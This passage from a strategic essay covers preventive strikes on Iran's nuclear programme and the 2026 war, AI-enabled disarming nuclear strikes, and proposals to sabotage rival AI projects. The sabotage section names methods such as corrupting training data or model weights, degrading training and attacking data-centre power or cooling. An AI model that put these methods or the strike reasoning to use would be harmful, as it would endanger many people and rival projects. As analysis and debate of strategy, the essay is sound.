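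Iran may have another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. It told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network there that was among the targets. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. An empty hall would be of little immediate use to Iran, but a working plant with access to the missing uranium could matter more than all three plants that the bombs hit.

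Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Even before the attack they had access to only part of Iran's nuclear programme, because in 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring agreed under the 2015 nuclear deal, including checks on centrifuge production. But they had still visited the enrichment plants and measured their output. In the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy.

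Iran has cited security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information as reasons for refusing inspectors access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). These may be pretexts, but an inspection report can help an attacker choose targets. In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, a target with no bomb can avoid an attack for certain by admitting inspectors. Iran had no bomb and had inspectors in its main enrichment plants, but Israel and the United States still bombed those plants. Iran was not fully transparent, since the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before the bombing began. Even so, other governments now have less reason to expect that inspections will protect them.

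### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, beginning a much longer war. Their targets again included nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reports that by mid-September, inspectors had had almost no access to Iranian nuclear facilities for six months.

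President Trump said he had started the war partly to keep Iran from ever obtaining a nuclear weapon, and in September he described Iran as having been "very close" to one. If Iran was that close in February, the strikes of June 2025 had held it back for only about eight months. Otherwise, the danger was less urgent than he suggested.

On 17 June 2026 Trump signed a preliminary agreement with Iran. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that under the agreement Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions and immediately allowed Iran to sell its oil freely. The United States therefore made economic concessions to get rid of the uranium, the one component that two bombing campaigns had not verifiably removed. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) reports that the two sides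 left the rest of the nuclear programme to a further two months of talks.

Those talks had little time to succeed, because the interim ceasefire collapsed in July. The two governments had indirect contact in New York in September, their first since the collapse, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026). Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reports that days of talks with Qatari mediators ended in early November with altered proposals but no breakthrough. No inspector has confirmed that Iran diluted any uranium.

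By early December the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz was at its most intense since the summer. *Fighting intensifying in Hormuz as US weighs renewed Iran offensive* (Israel National News, 2026) cited American officials who said that Iran had damaged at least 15 commercial ships under American protection in the second half of November, and that the United States had lost 69 military drones since February. More frequent American strikes had failed to stop the attacks on shipping. The Pentagon called most of this information inaccurate.

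Neither Iran nor the United States seems eager for a larger war. Iranian officials have privately acknowledged that they lack the means to attack American warships and don't want to resume full-scale combat, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has urged Washington to approve another offensive, whose targets would include suspected nuclear and chemical weapons facilities. Trump has not decided, but he has said that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it has a new government. He argues that an American blockade of Iranian ports makes both a deal and renewed American military action unnecessary.

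On 4 December, Iran's top security official said that Iran's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. A state with no known nuclear weapon is making demands of a far stronger opponent by threatening the world's oil supply. The blockade hasn't made Iran give way, though American escorts have limited Iran's leverage by guiding more than 4,000 commercial ships through the strait. Fuhrmann had said that attacking Iran's nuclear facilities could lead to the strait's closure. The attacks set back the nuclear capacity that Israel and the United States feared most, and Iran responded by using its existing ability to disrupt shipping.

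### Whether the strikes on Iran worked

Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran lost its known operating enrichment plants and many experienced people. Eighteen months after the first attack, it is not known to have built or tested a bomb. Rebuilding a large plant would be difficult while Israeli and American intelligence are watching. The missing uranium may also be under rubble, and there is a good chance that satellites would detect any attempt by Iran to dig it out.

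The strikes may also have deterred other states. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes the strategist Matthew Kroenig as arguing that leaders must now expect an illegal weapons programme to bring "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". The opinion piece rejects his view that bombing is a promising method of arms control. Leaders could also draw the opposite lesson from North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and has avoided such an attack. It is too early to tell which lesson they have drawn, since a government that starts a secret programme will not announce it.

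Iran has not tested a bomb, but that alone does not show that the strikes prevented one. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since 2021 without building a weapon, and it might have continued to hold back if nobody had attacked. The strikes prevented a bomb only if Iran would otherwise have built one by now. Critics who argue that the strikes made Iran want a bomb more have only indirect evidence so far.

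Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) judged in September that Iran's case for building a weapon might be getting stronger. It cited alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. The head of Iran's atomic agency said in October that the country would not give up enrichment, according to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda. But Iran had held that position for years, and a state can enrich uranium without deciding to build a bomb. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is consistent with hiding a weapons effort, but also with only wanting to protect its remaining sites from attack.

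Iran's motive to get a bomb has very probably grown, since two attacks in nine months gave it a strong reason to want a deterrent. We don't know whether its leaders have acted on that motive. The strikes reduced what Iran could do quickly at its known plants, but they also made outsiders much less certain about what it could do elsewhere. In June 2025 outsiders could have relied on a count of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, but now they have to guess how much Iran has.

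### Striking again and again

If a strike only delays a programme, the attacker can plan to strike again. Israeli strategists call this "mowing the grass". The attacker accepts that the opponent will rebuild and tries to destroy each new effort before it becomes dangerous. The Allies followed a version of this policy in Norway between 1942 and 1944, when they attacked the heavy-water plant several times and finally sank a ferry carrying its output.

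Whether repeated strikes cost less than an agreement depends largely on how long each strike delays the programme. Suppose each strike costs 5 units and the attacker discounts future costs by 5% a year. If a strike delays the programme by ten years, an endless series of strikes costs about 12 units in today's terms. If the delay is only two years, the series costs about 51. A reliable agreement that cost 30 units would therefore be worthwhile only in the second case.

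The risk of missing an attempt to rebuild also accumulates. If each attempt has a 10% chance of going unnoticed until the weapon is ready, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 41%. A policy that stops nine attempts in ten may therefore be inadequate against a weapon that could do catastrophic harm.

A policy of repeated strikes would require few strikes if it convinced the target to stop rebuilding. But, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, the target will stop only if it thinks the attacker is likely enough to detect a secret programme. A strike that leads the target to expel inspectors can therefore undermine the policy by making another secret attempt harder to detect and so more attractive. The attacker's spies would then have to gather the information that inspectors used to collect.

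Targeted states also learn from each attack. Iraq turned to a more secretive programme after the 1981 attack. Iran started work on the Pickaxe Mountain site after a 2020 explosion, which it blamed on sabotage, destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at nearby Natanz. Digging underground sites takes time and money, so the attacks that prompt it cause some delay. But each later strike needs bigger bombs or better intelligence to cause the same delay.

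The value of the delay depends on what happens during it. Delay was valuable in Syria, where the government lost control of the area around its reactor, and in Iraq, which lost a war. A dominant power could also use the time to negotiate, as the United States tried to do in 2026. If nothing else changes, it eventually has to decide again whether to strike, and by then the target has hidden more of its programme.

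### What a much stronger attacker would change

The United States already had an enormous advantage over Iran in aircraft, bombs and satellites. It could destroy almost any building it could find and reach, but eighteen months after the strikes there is still no verified account of Iran's uranium. More of these weapons and satellites would help only a little. A dominant power would gain more from a lead in AI that helped it find things, for example by searching satellite images and intercepted messages for signs of a hidden plant, or by breaking into the computers of the people running it.

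Being able to locate the target's uranium could change the result of a strike considerably. The attacker might seize or bury the uranium, and a target that expected this would have less reason to rebuild. But the target would also adapt, perhaps by keeping its most important work off computer networks. No past strike shows which side would gain more, because those since 1942 have all been contests between human intelligence services and human programme managers.

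AI could also make programmes easier to rebuild. Killing scientists delays a programme because their experience is hard to replace, but capable AI systems could supply part of it to the scientists' successors. A dominant power that controlled access to the best systems might prevent this, but models with publicly available weights would be harder to withhold.

The nuclear cases are a poor guide to attacks on biological weapons. Enriching uranium takes large plants or, for the last stage, a stock of material made in such plants. A small group working on a pathogen could use an ordinary laboratory, which would give an attacker far less to bomb. Even after destroying the laboratory, the attacker could not be sure it had destroyed every sample.

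None of the countries had a nuclear weapon when Israel and the United States bombed these programmes. If a strike missed something, the result was usually a shorter delay. Against an opponent that already had a usable weapon, a strike could miss the weapon itself.

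## Disarming an opponent that can already retaliate

If a strike on a finished arsenal misses one weapon, the attacker may lose a city. The attacker therefore has to find every weapon and hit them all almost at once, before the first explosions alert the other crews. It then has to intercept or survive any retaliation from the weapons that remain. Strategists call a completely successful attack a "splendid first strike". An opponent has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating force.

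### The chance of missing nothing

Suppose a threatener has 50 launchers, and a disarming strike has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and on average one launcher survives. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 95%. A smaller arsenal is easier to destroy completely. If the threatener has only ten launchers, the attacker has an 82% chance of destroying them all at 98% per launcher.

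In practice, whether one launcher survives probably depends on whether others do. An attacker that has broken into the network reporting every launcher's position may find either all of them or none. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 98% chance of destroying all 50 launchers, rather than the 36% chance it would have if they were independent, and a 2% chance of destroying none. Dependence can also hurt the attacker, for instance if destroying some launchers warns the rest, or if bombs used on one leave too few for another. If every attack left exactly one launcher, the attacker would still destroy 98% of them but would never destroy them all.

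*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much success must be worth to justify such a gamble. If π is the chance of success, D the damage after a failure and I the cost of attacking, success must be worth at least

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With D at 1,000 and I at 20, this comes to about 74 when π is 95% and about 1,800 when π is 36%. The attacker also has to consider the risk of leaving the weapons alone. If the threatener had a 2% chance of using them each year, the cumulative risk would reach the better strike's 5% chance of failure in about two and a half years and the worse strike's 64% chance in 50 years.

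The formula treats every failure as equally bad. Strategists dispute this, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, discussed in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation" because it considers losing two cities very different from losing 20. That view makes a strike on a small arsenal easier to contemplate, since even a complete failure might leave most of the attacker's country intact.

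### How AI could make a strike feasible

States protect their arsenals by hardening them, hiding them and building more weapons than an enemy can destroy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017) that technology is eroding the first two protections, while cuts since the Cold War have weakened the third. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If each warhead's result is independent, a 99.9% chance of destroying a silo required more than 70 warheads in 1985 and three in 2017.

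Hidden weapons are harder to attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Radar satellites, drones and faster data processing have since made such weapons easier to find. Even submarines have not always been safe. Lieber and Press note that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. They expect the strongest countries to keep forces that can survive an attack, and weaker countries with small arsenals to have trouble doing so.

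*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for a disarming strike. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has prevented such strikes, and that AI could make military hardware cheaper by automating most of the design and engineering. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to find mobile launchers and submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands.

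Disarming a nuclear-armed opponent is easiest with a surprise attack in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime, so the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. He thinks only the United States or China could attempt this, two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

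Missile defence is much more useful after a disarming strike than before one. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit by Pimpale's figures. Four of them fired at one missile would stop it about 96% of the time if their failures were independent. At four per missile, the whole stock could engage only 11 missiles, far too few to stop a full attack. But if a strike had already targeted 50 single-missile launchers with a 98% chance of destroying each, the same interceptors would raise the chance that no missile lands from 36% to about 96%. This assumes that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys, whereas a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

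Pimpale's cost argument is weaker than his engineering argument. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, until AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000. But at the two launch companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating both would cut costs by only a factor of two or three, while his example requires a factor of 100. The rest of the reduction would have to come from manufacturing and parts. He expects savings there too, because some satellite parts cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

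His timetable, however, may be too slow. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but AI agents already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The defender may be unable to keep up. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI makes these submarines trackable, their owner can't quickly replace them.

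### Why it could still fail

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues argues, to the contrary, that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and that nobody can rehearse it against the real target. He doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the opponent has fooled the attacker's sensors, a strike with a calculated 95% chance of success has at most about an 86% chance.

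The defender also has many simple countermeasures. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move submarines into large lakes where enemy ships can't follow. It can hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Missile defence can't stop a bomb that is already in place. Fearon grants that a sufficiently capable AI might detect all such smuggling, but he doesn't see how an attacker could be sure that it had found everything.

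Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in a 2023 book. Fearon reports that Geist argues sensor fusion (combining readings from many sensors into one picture of where everything is) may be computationally intractable in this setting even for quantum computers. Geist and Alvin Moon (2025) discuss how computational complexity and physics would limit superintelligent systems more generally. Results about intractability often concern the hardest cases or exact answers, so an attacker might still find most launchers with good approximations. But the attacker needs to find all of them, and the defender can use decoys to make the problem harder. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

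An attacker that finds a launcher may still miss it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the attacker must pass the location to a weapon, which takes time to arrive while the launcher moves. After a half-hour missile flight, a truck travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was found, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A ten-minute flight reduces the area to about 310 square kilometres. Roads would narrow the search. If the attacker never lost sight of the truck, a weapon that could correct its course in flight would largely solve the problem.

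A cyberattack could in theory stop an opponent from launching weapons that the attacker never found. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, but also the hardest to assess. An attacker can't test its malware on the real command network without risking discovery, and discovery could look like the start of a war. Fearon recommends isolating these networks more rigorously from outside connections, and adds that disabling communications would probably work only for a time. Even cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed.

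Some writers nevertheless expect AI to overcome all these obstacles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. To gain one, a state would have to cut the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. They report that Coates, in forthcoming work, concludes that the technical conditions make this unlikely even for a state that alone has powerful AI.

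The two sides disagree less about small arsenals than about large ones. Fearon's claim covers states whose nuclear forces are well prepared to survive an attack, and Lieber and Press doubt that weaker states can keep their forces that well prepared. Russia or China could probably preserve enough weapons to retaliate unless AI progress greatly outpaced their countermeasures. A poor state with ten launchers and few places to hide them is much more exposed, especially if it doesn't know how well the dominant power can find them. Unlike thousands of new interceptors, better analysis of existing satellite images could give an attacker a large advantage without the target noticing.

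Even then, a leader would have to trust the analysis enough to launch a nuclear attack based on it. Lalwani doubts that an American president would do so if an AI system appeared to have located every Chinese weapon. In the 1940s, before the Soviet Union had the bomb, American leaders held back partly because they did not want to be seen as aggressors.

### What a frightened threatener does

A disarming capability could end extortion without being used, if the threatener recognised that its weapons were useless and gave way. Pimpale sees this as the main attraction of building such a capability openly. But building it openly also gives the threatener time to prepare countermeasures. Building it in secret avoids that problem, but then the attacker gains nothing unless it strikes.

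A threatener that fears a strike would seldom gain by firing first in peacetime, because the dominant power would destroy it in return. It gains more by making sure its weapons will be fired if it is attacked, but each way of doing this makes an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

A government that fears a disarming strike may plan to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and told his superiors so. A government that expects to lose its whole arsenal within ten minutes has little time to decide whether an alarm is false, and it has more reason to believe the alarm if it knows that its opponent has been preparing a disarming strike.

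Dispersing the weapons makes them harder to hit, but it puts them on public roads and may look like preparation for an attack. It also gives the dominant power a reason to strike before the launchers leave their garrisons. Fearon thinks a premeditated disarming strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to move first.

A government can also let local commanders launch without orders, in case an attack kills its leaders. Suppose ten commanders have this authority, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of launching by mistake or without good reason. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% a year. If the chance that the threatener would carry out its threat was originally 2% a year, trying to disarm it has more than tripled the total risk.

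The Soviet Union partly automated the launch decision. By most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, the system would pass launch authority to local commanders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation may also help a threatener. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work in which automated nuclear threats were more credible because they reduced human control. Automating a threat is one way to follow Ellsberg's advice that a blackmailer bind himself irrevocably.

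Militaries usually dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, which may limit how far they automate them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* expects states to take fewer risks with automation the more confident they are that their weapons would survive an attack. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be among the most tempted to take those risks. A dominant power that makes small arsenals more vulnerable therefore puts pressure on the governments most likely to respond dangerously, even if it doesn't intend a strike. Patell and Guest argue that merely perceiving a severe threat might provoke extreme preventive action, even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible.

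### Weapons without launchers

Calculating whether a disarming strike would succeed requires a known number of targets. Nuclear weapons suit this calculation fairly well because they need scarce material and usually a large delivery vehicle. A threatener with biological weapons could regrow its whole stock from a single surviving vial. It could also give a sample to an accomplice abroad, with instructions to release it if contact stopped, which would serve the same purpose as Perimeter at less expense.

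A cyber weapon is even easier to copy, but the victim may be able to disarm it by fixing its own systems. If the threat depends on a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, repairing the flaw removes the threat from everyone who planned to exploit it. Vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation similarly defend against pathogens, though they usually reduce the harm without eliminating it. These defences resemble missile defence, except that they don't require a first strike to reduce the size of the attack.

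Threateners with pathogens or cyberattacks have trouble proving what they have without helping their victim defend against it. A group that sends a sample of a new pathogen gives its victim a start on a vaccine, and a hacker who demonstrates an attack may reveal the flaw it exploits. A state, by contrast, can parade its missiles without making them much easier to stop. The dominant power can take advantage of the pathogen group's or hacker's difficulty by demanding proof, but if none comes, it may have to treat the threat as a bluff.

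A successful method of disarming nuclear states could make biological weapons more common. Pimpale lists them among the possible responses of a state whose nuclear deterrent is failing. If a state replaced its nuclear weapons with biological ones, the dominant power could no longer count the state's arsenal, and the new weapons might infect the state's own population.

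## Sabotage and strikes against rival AI projects

A government that fears what others might build with advanced AI could act earlier and disable the AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known proposal of this kind, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They envision rival great powers keeping one another from becoming dominant by threatening to sabotage each other's AI. Much of this reasoning changes if one power is already far ahead.

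### How MAIM would work

MAIM is a response to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system might quickly develop weapons that its rivals could not resist, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. Either danger would give rivals reason to disable a project to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state will foresee this and not bid openly for dominance.

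The main trigger for sabotage or strikes is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human direction and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that a huge fleet of AIs building their own successors would clearly justify disruption. They agree with critics that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) would be too vague a threshold. But AI already assists with AI research, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when people had stopped directing the work.

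The response would start with espionage and become harsher if the project continued. Next, an insider might corrupt the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or hackers might covertly degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this stage to Stuxnet. If it failed, rivals could attack openly through the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply. Beyond that, they could bomb the data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

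They expect the threat to work because leading AI projects are easier to damage than to protect. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the hardware costs billions of dollars and fills buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that warned of such weaknesses in the new American datacenters. A state could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the AI race.

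To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments explain the steps of escalation to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and eventually admit inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until inspections and AI chip monitoring can support a more stable arrangement.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers hold back because each could retaliate after any attack, but MAIM relies on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, call MAIM preemption, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most of it would be prevention rather than preemption, since no attack would be imminent. The comparison is less encouraging than it was in September 2025, because five months later the United States and Israel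 were at war with Iran again.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND published an early reply in March 2025. They objected that a state loses little by defying the threat, because it ends up in much the same position, without superintelligence, whether it gives up its project voluntarily or a rival wrecks it.

A simple inequality shows the force of this. Let V be the value of succeeding, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and c the cost of trying. The state gains by racing when

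(1 − s) × V > c

If V is 100 and c is 5, the state races even when sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it, because the remaining 10% chance of success is worth 10. To deter it, rivals need to add a penalty P that it suffers whenever they stop the project, so that racing pays only when

(1 − s) × V > c + s × P

A penalty of 10 would raise the right side to 14, and the state would hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection similarly. A state that races anyway must spend heavily on protecting its project, which raises c. Hardening the project and refusing to talk also reveal the state's intentions and give its rivals grounds for harsher measures, which raise P. But once sabotage has failed to deter a state, harsher measures mean attacks on its territory or other interests, which could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

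In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the trio's other objections. He doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A saboteur might not need to hit that many, since access to a few sites could be enough to delay the most advanced project. But the delay might be short, because a company can keep copies of its model's weights in several places. Destroying a data centre may therefore set a project back much less than destroying the al-Kibar reactor set back Syria.

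A state that reached superintelligence first could use it to block sabotage, so its rivals would also have to act before then, on weaker evidence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that they could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage harmless work. If AI research sped up so much that superintelligence arrived within days or weeks, they might have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this taking months to years. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* agrees that this would probably give China time to notice and respond, unless a large algorithmic breakthrough took it by surprise.

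Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the race itself. That is partly right, since governments would fear a rival's breakthrough even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, and its defenders advise against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that once covert sabotage stops working, a state that feels threatened has to choose between attacking openly and accepting its rival's progress, which makes the balance unstable.

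Rivals may sabotage each other even when both would prefer a truce. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a game in which both players choose sabotage if they meet only once. Suppose, in an invented example, that each side gets 3 units a year if neither sabotages and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. In any single year, each side then gets more by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

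A truce can still hold over many years if the first sabotage that the victim traces to its rival ends it for good. Let m be the chance of tracing it, and d the weight that each side gives to next year relative to this one. With these payoffs the truce holds when

d ≥ 1 / (1 + 2m)

If the victim always identifies the culprit, d has to be at least 0.33, and if it does so only a quarter of the time, at least 0.67. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a sabotaged project fails no matter who sabotaged it. A truce does depend on attribution, and also on both sides expecting the game to continue. A side that thinks its rival will have superintelligence next year may give the years after that very little weight. There is some hope in Root's extended model, where shared dangers such as misuse and uncontrolled AI can create conditions for cooperation.

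### When only one side can sabotage

Deterrence under MAIM is mutual because the leader's own projects are also exposed to sabotage. If a dominant power could disable everyone else's projects and protect its own, sabotage would preserve a monopoly instead of preventing one, and nothing comparable would restrain that power. It could demand inspections of others while refusing them itself.

This would be safer in one respect, because no two powers would be racing to sabotage each other first. States trying to catch up would also face a high s and a high P, so many would probably not try. But the inequality describes a contest for superintelligence, and an extortionist needs much less. A group that wanted help with a pathogen could run a downloaded model on a modest number of chips, and attacking a data centre would not erase its copy. One-sided sabotage therefore does more to keep a dominant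 power ahead of other states than to protect it from small groups with dangerous weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with such groups separately, mainly by keeping chips and dangerous capabilities from them.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. One possible reason, based on the model behind the commitment problem, is that a state that already has AGI may expect to win easily, whereas a state about to fall behind has to attack a strong opponent to prevent an advantage that may never appear.

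RAND later published the analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The working paper compared the two motives for preventive "war", while the later version compares them for preventive "attacks". Attacks include limited strikes that never grow into a war, so the low estimate for war does not apply to attacks in general.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from the RAND version:

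- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well the various preventive strategies would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the fear of excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The possibility of extortion can affect a state's decision to attack a rival's AI project. An attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever is first will stay ahead. They must also believe that they can attack without starting a general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack.

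Leaders may not hold such beliefs. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then to copy their work and use it more effectively. A Chinese government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories and would gain nothing by sabotaging them.

Some American analysts are now considering US strikes on Chinese AI projects. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Stokes wants the US government to consider extreme measures if a surprise breakthrough brings China to AGI first, or close to it. These measures include military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before China has AGI.

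This would be an attack to prevent a monopoly, the kind that Burdette and Demelash consider less likely. If the United States waited until the system was running, China could already have copied it to other sites. An earlier strike might do more good but would rest on weaker evidence. Either way, American forces would be bombing the territory of a nuclear-armed state, and Chinese leaders might not believe that the attack would stop at data centres.

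### Data centres under fire

The weaker side carried out the first prominent wartime attacks on data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Gulf, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Amazon confirmed structural damage.

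To do this, Iran needed drones and large commercial buildings within their range, but it did not need to match American technology. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the huge data center campuses now under construction to become strategic targets in future wars. A dominant power that places its computing in exposed countries may give a much weaker opponent something new to threaten, just as Iran can already threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

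The attacks are weaker evidence for MAIM. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Its drones hit nearby sites, whereas the most important American projects are mostly thousands of kilometres away, in a country with far better defences. Damaging a data centre also may not stop the work done there, because a cloud company can often move it elsewhere. Brookings therefore treats the location of data centres as a strategic choice, and asks which work belongs in which countries and on what conditions.

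### Making an attack pointless

Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash propose building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres as a remedy, so that no project depends on a few vulnerable sites. This is nearly the opposite of keeping projects exposed to attack. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a failed attack is more dangerous than a project that can't be stopped.

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection doesn't require a credible threat, but a state has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for unprotected targets. Threatening retaliation is cheaper when the state already has strong armed forces, but it may not deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.

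A state that is behind may also gain from sabotaging the leader, even if the leader retaliates in kind. Suppose the leader is two months from superintelligence and its rival is fourteen months away, and sabotage sets each back six months. The rival is still a year behind, but the leader now needs eight months, during which the rival can steal the leader's methods, negotiate or attack again. To deter the rival, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the rival's AI projects.

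Mazarr mainly recommends reassurance and resilience. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-related harm. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one side absolute power. In his view, the likelier dangers are a series of separate incidents, such as an attempt to make a pathogen or an AI system causing harm by itself, and bombing a great power's data centres would do nothing about most of them.

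This seems right about small groups, since defences against pathogens and cyberattacks work even if nobody has found the attacker. Mazarr's approach to great powers depends much more on gradual progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written about doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. If that happened, a promise not to attack might not last, because the side left behind would fear the sudden loss that Mazarr thinks unlikely.

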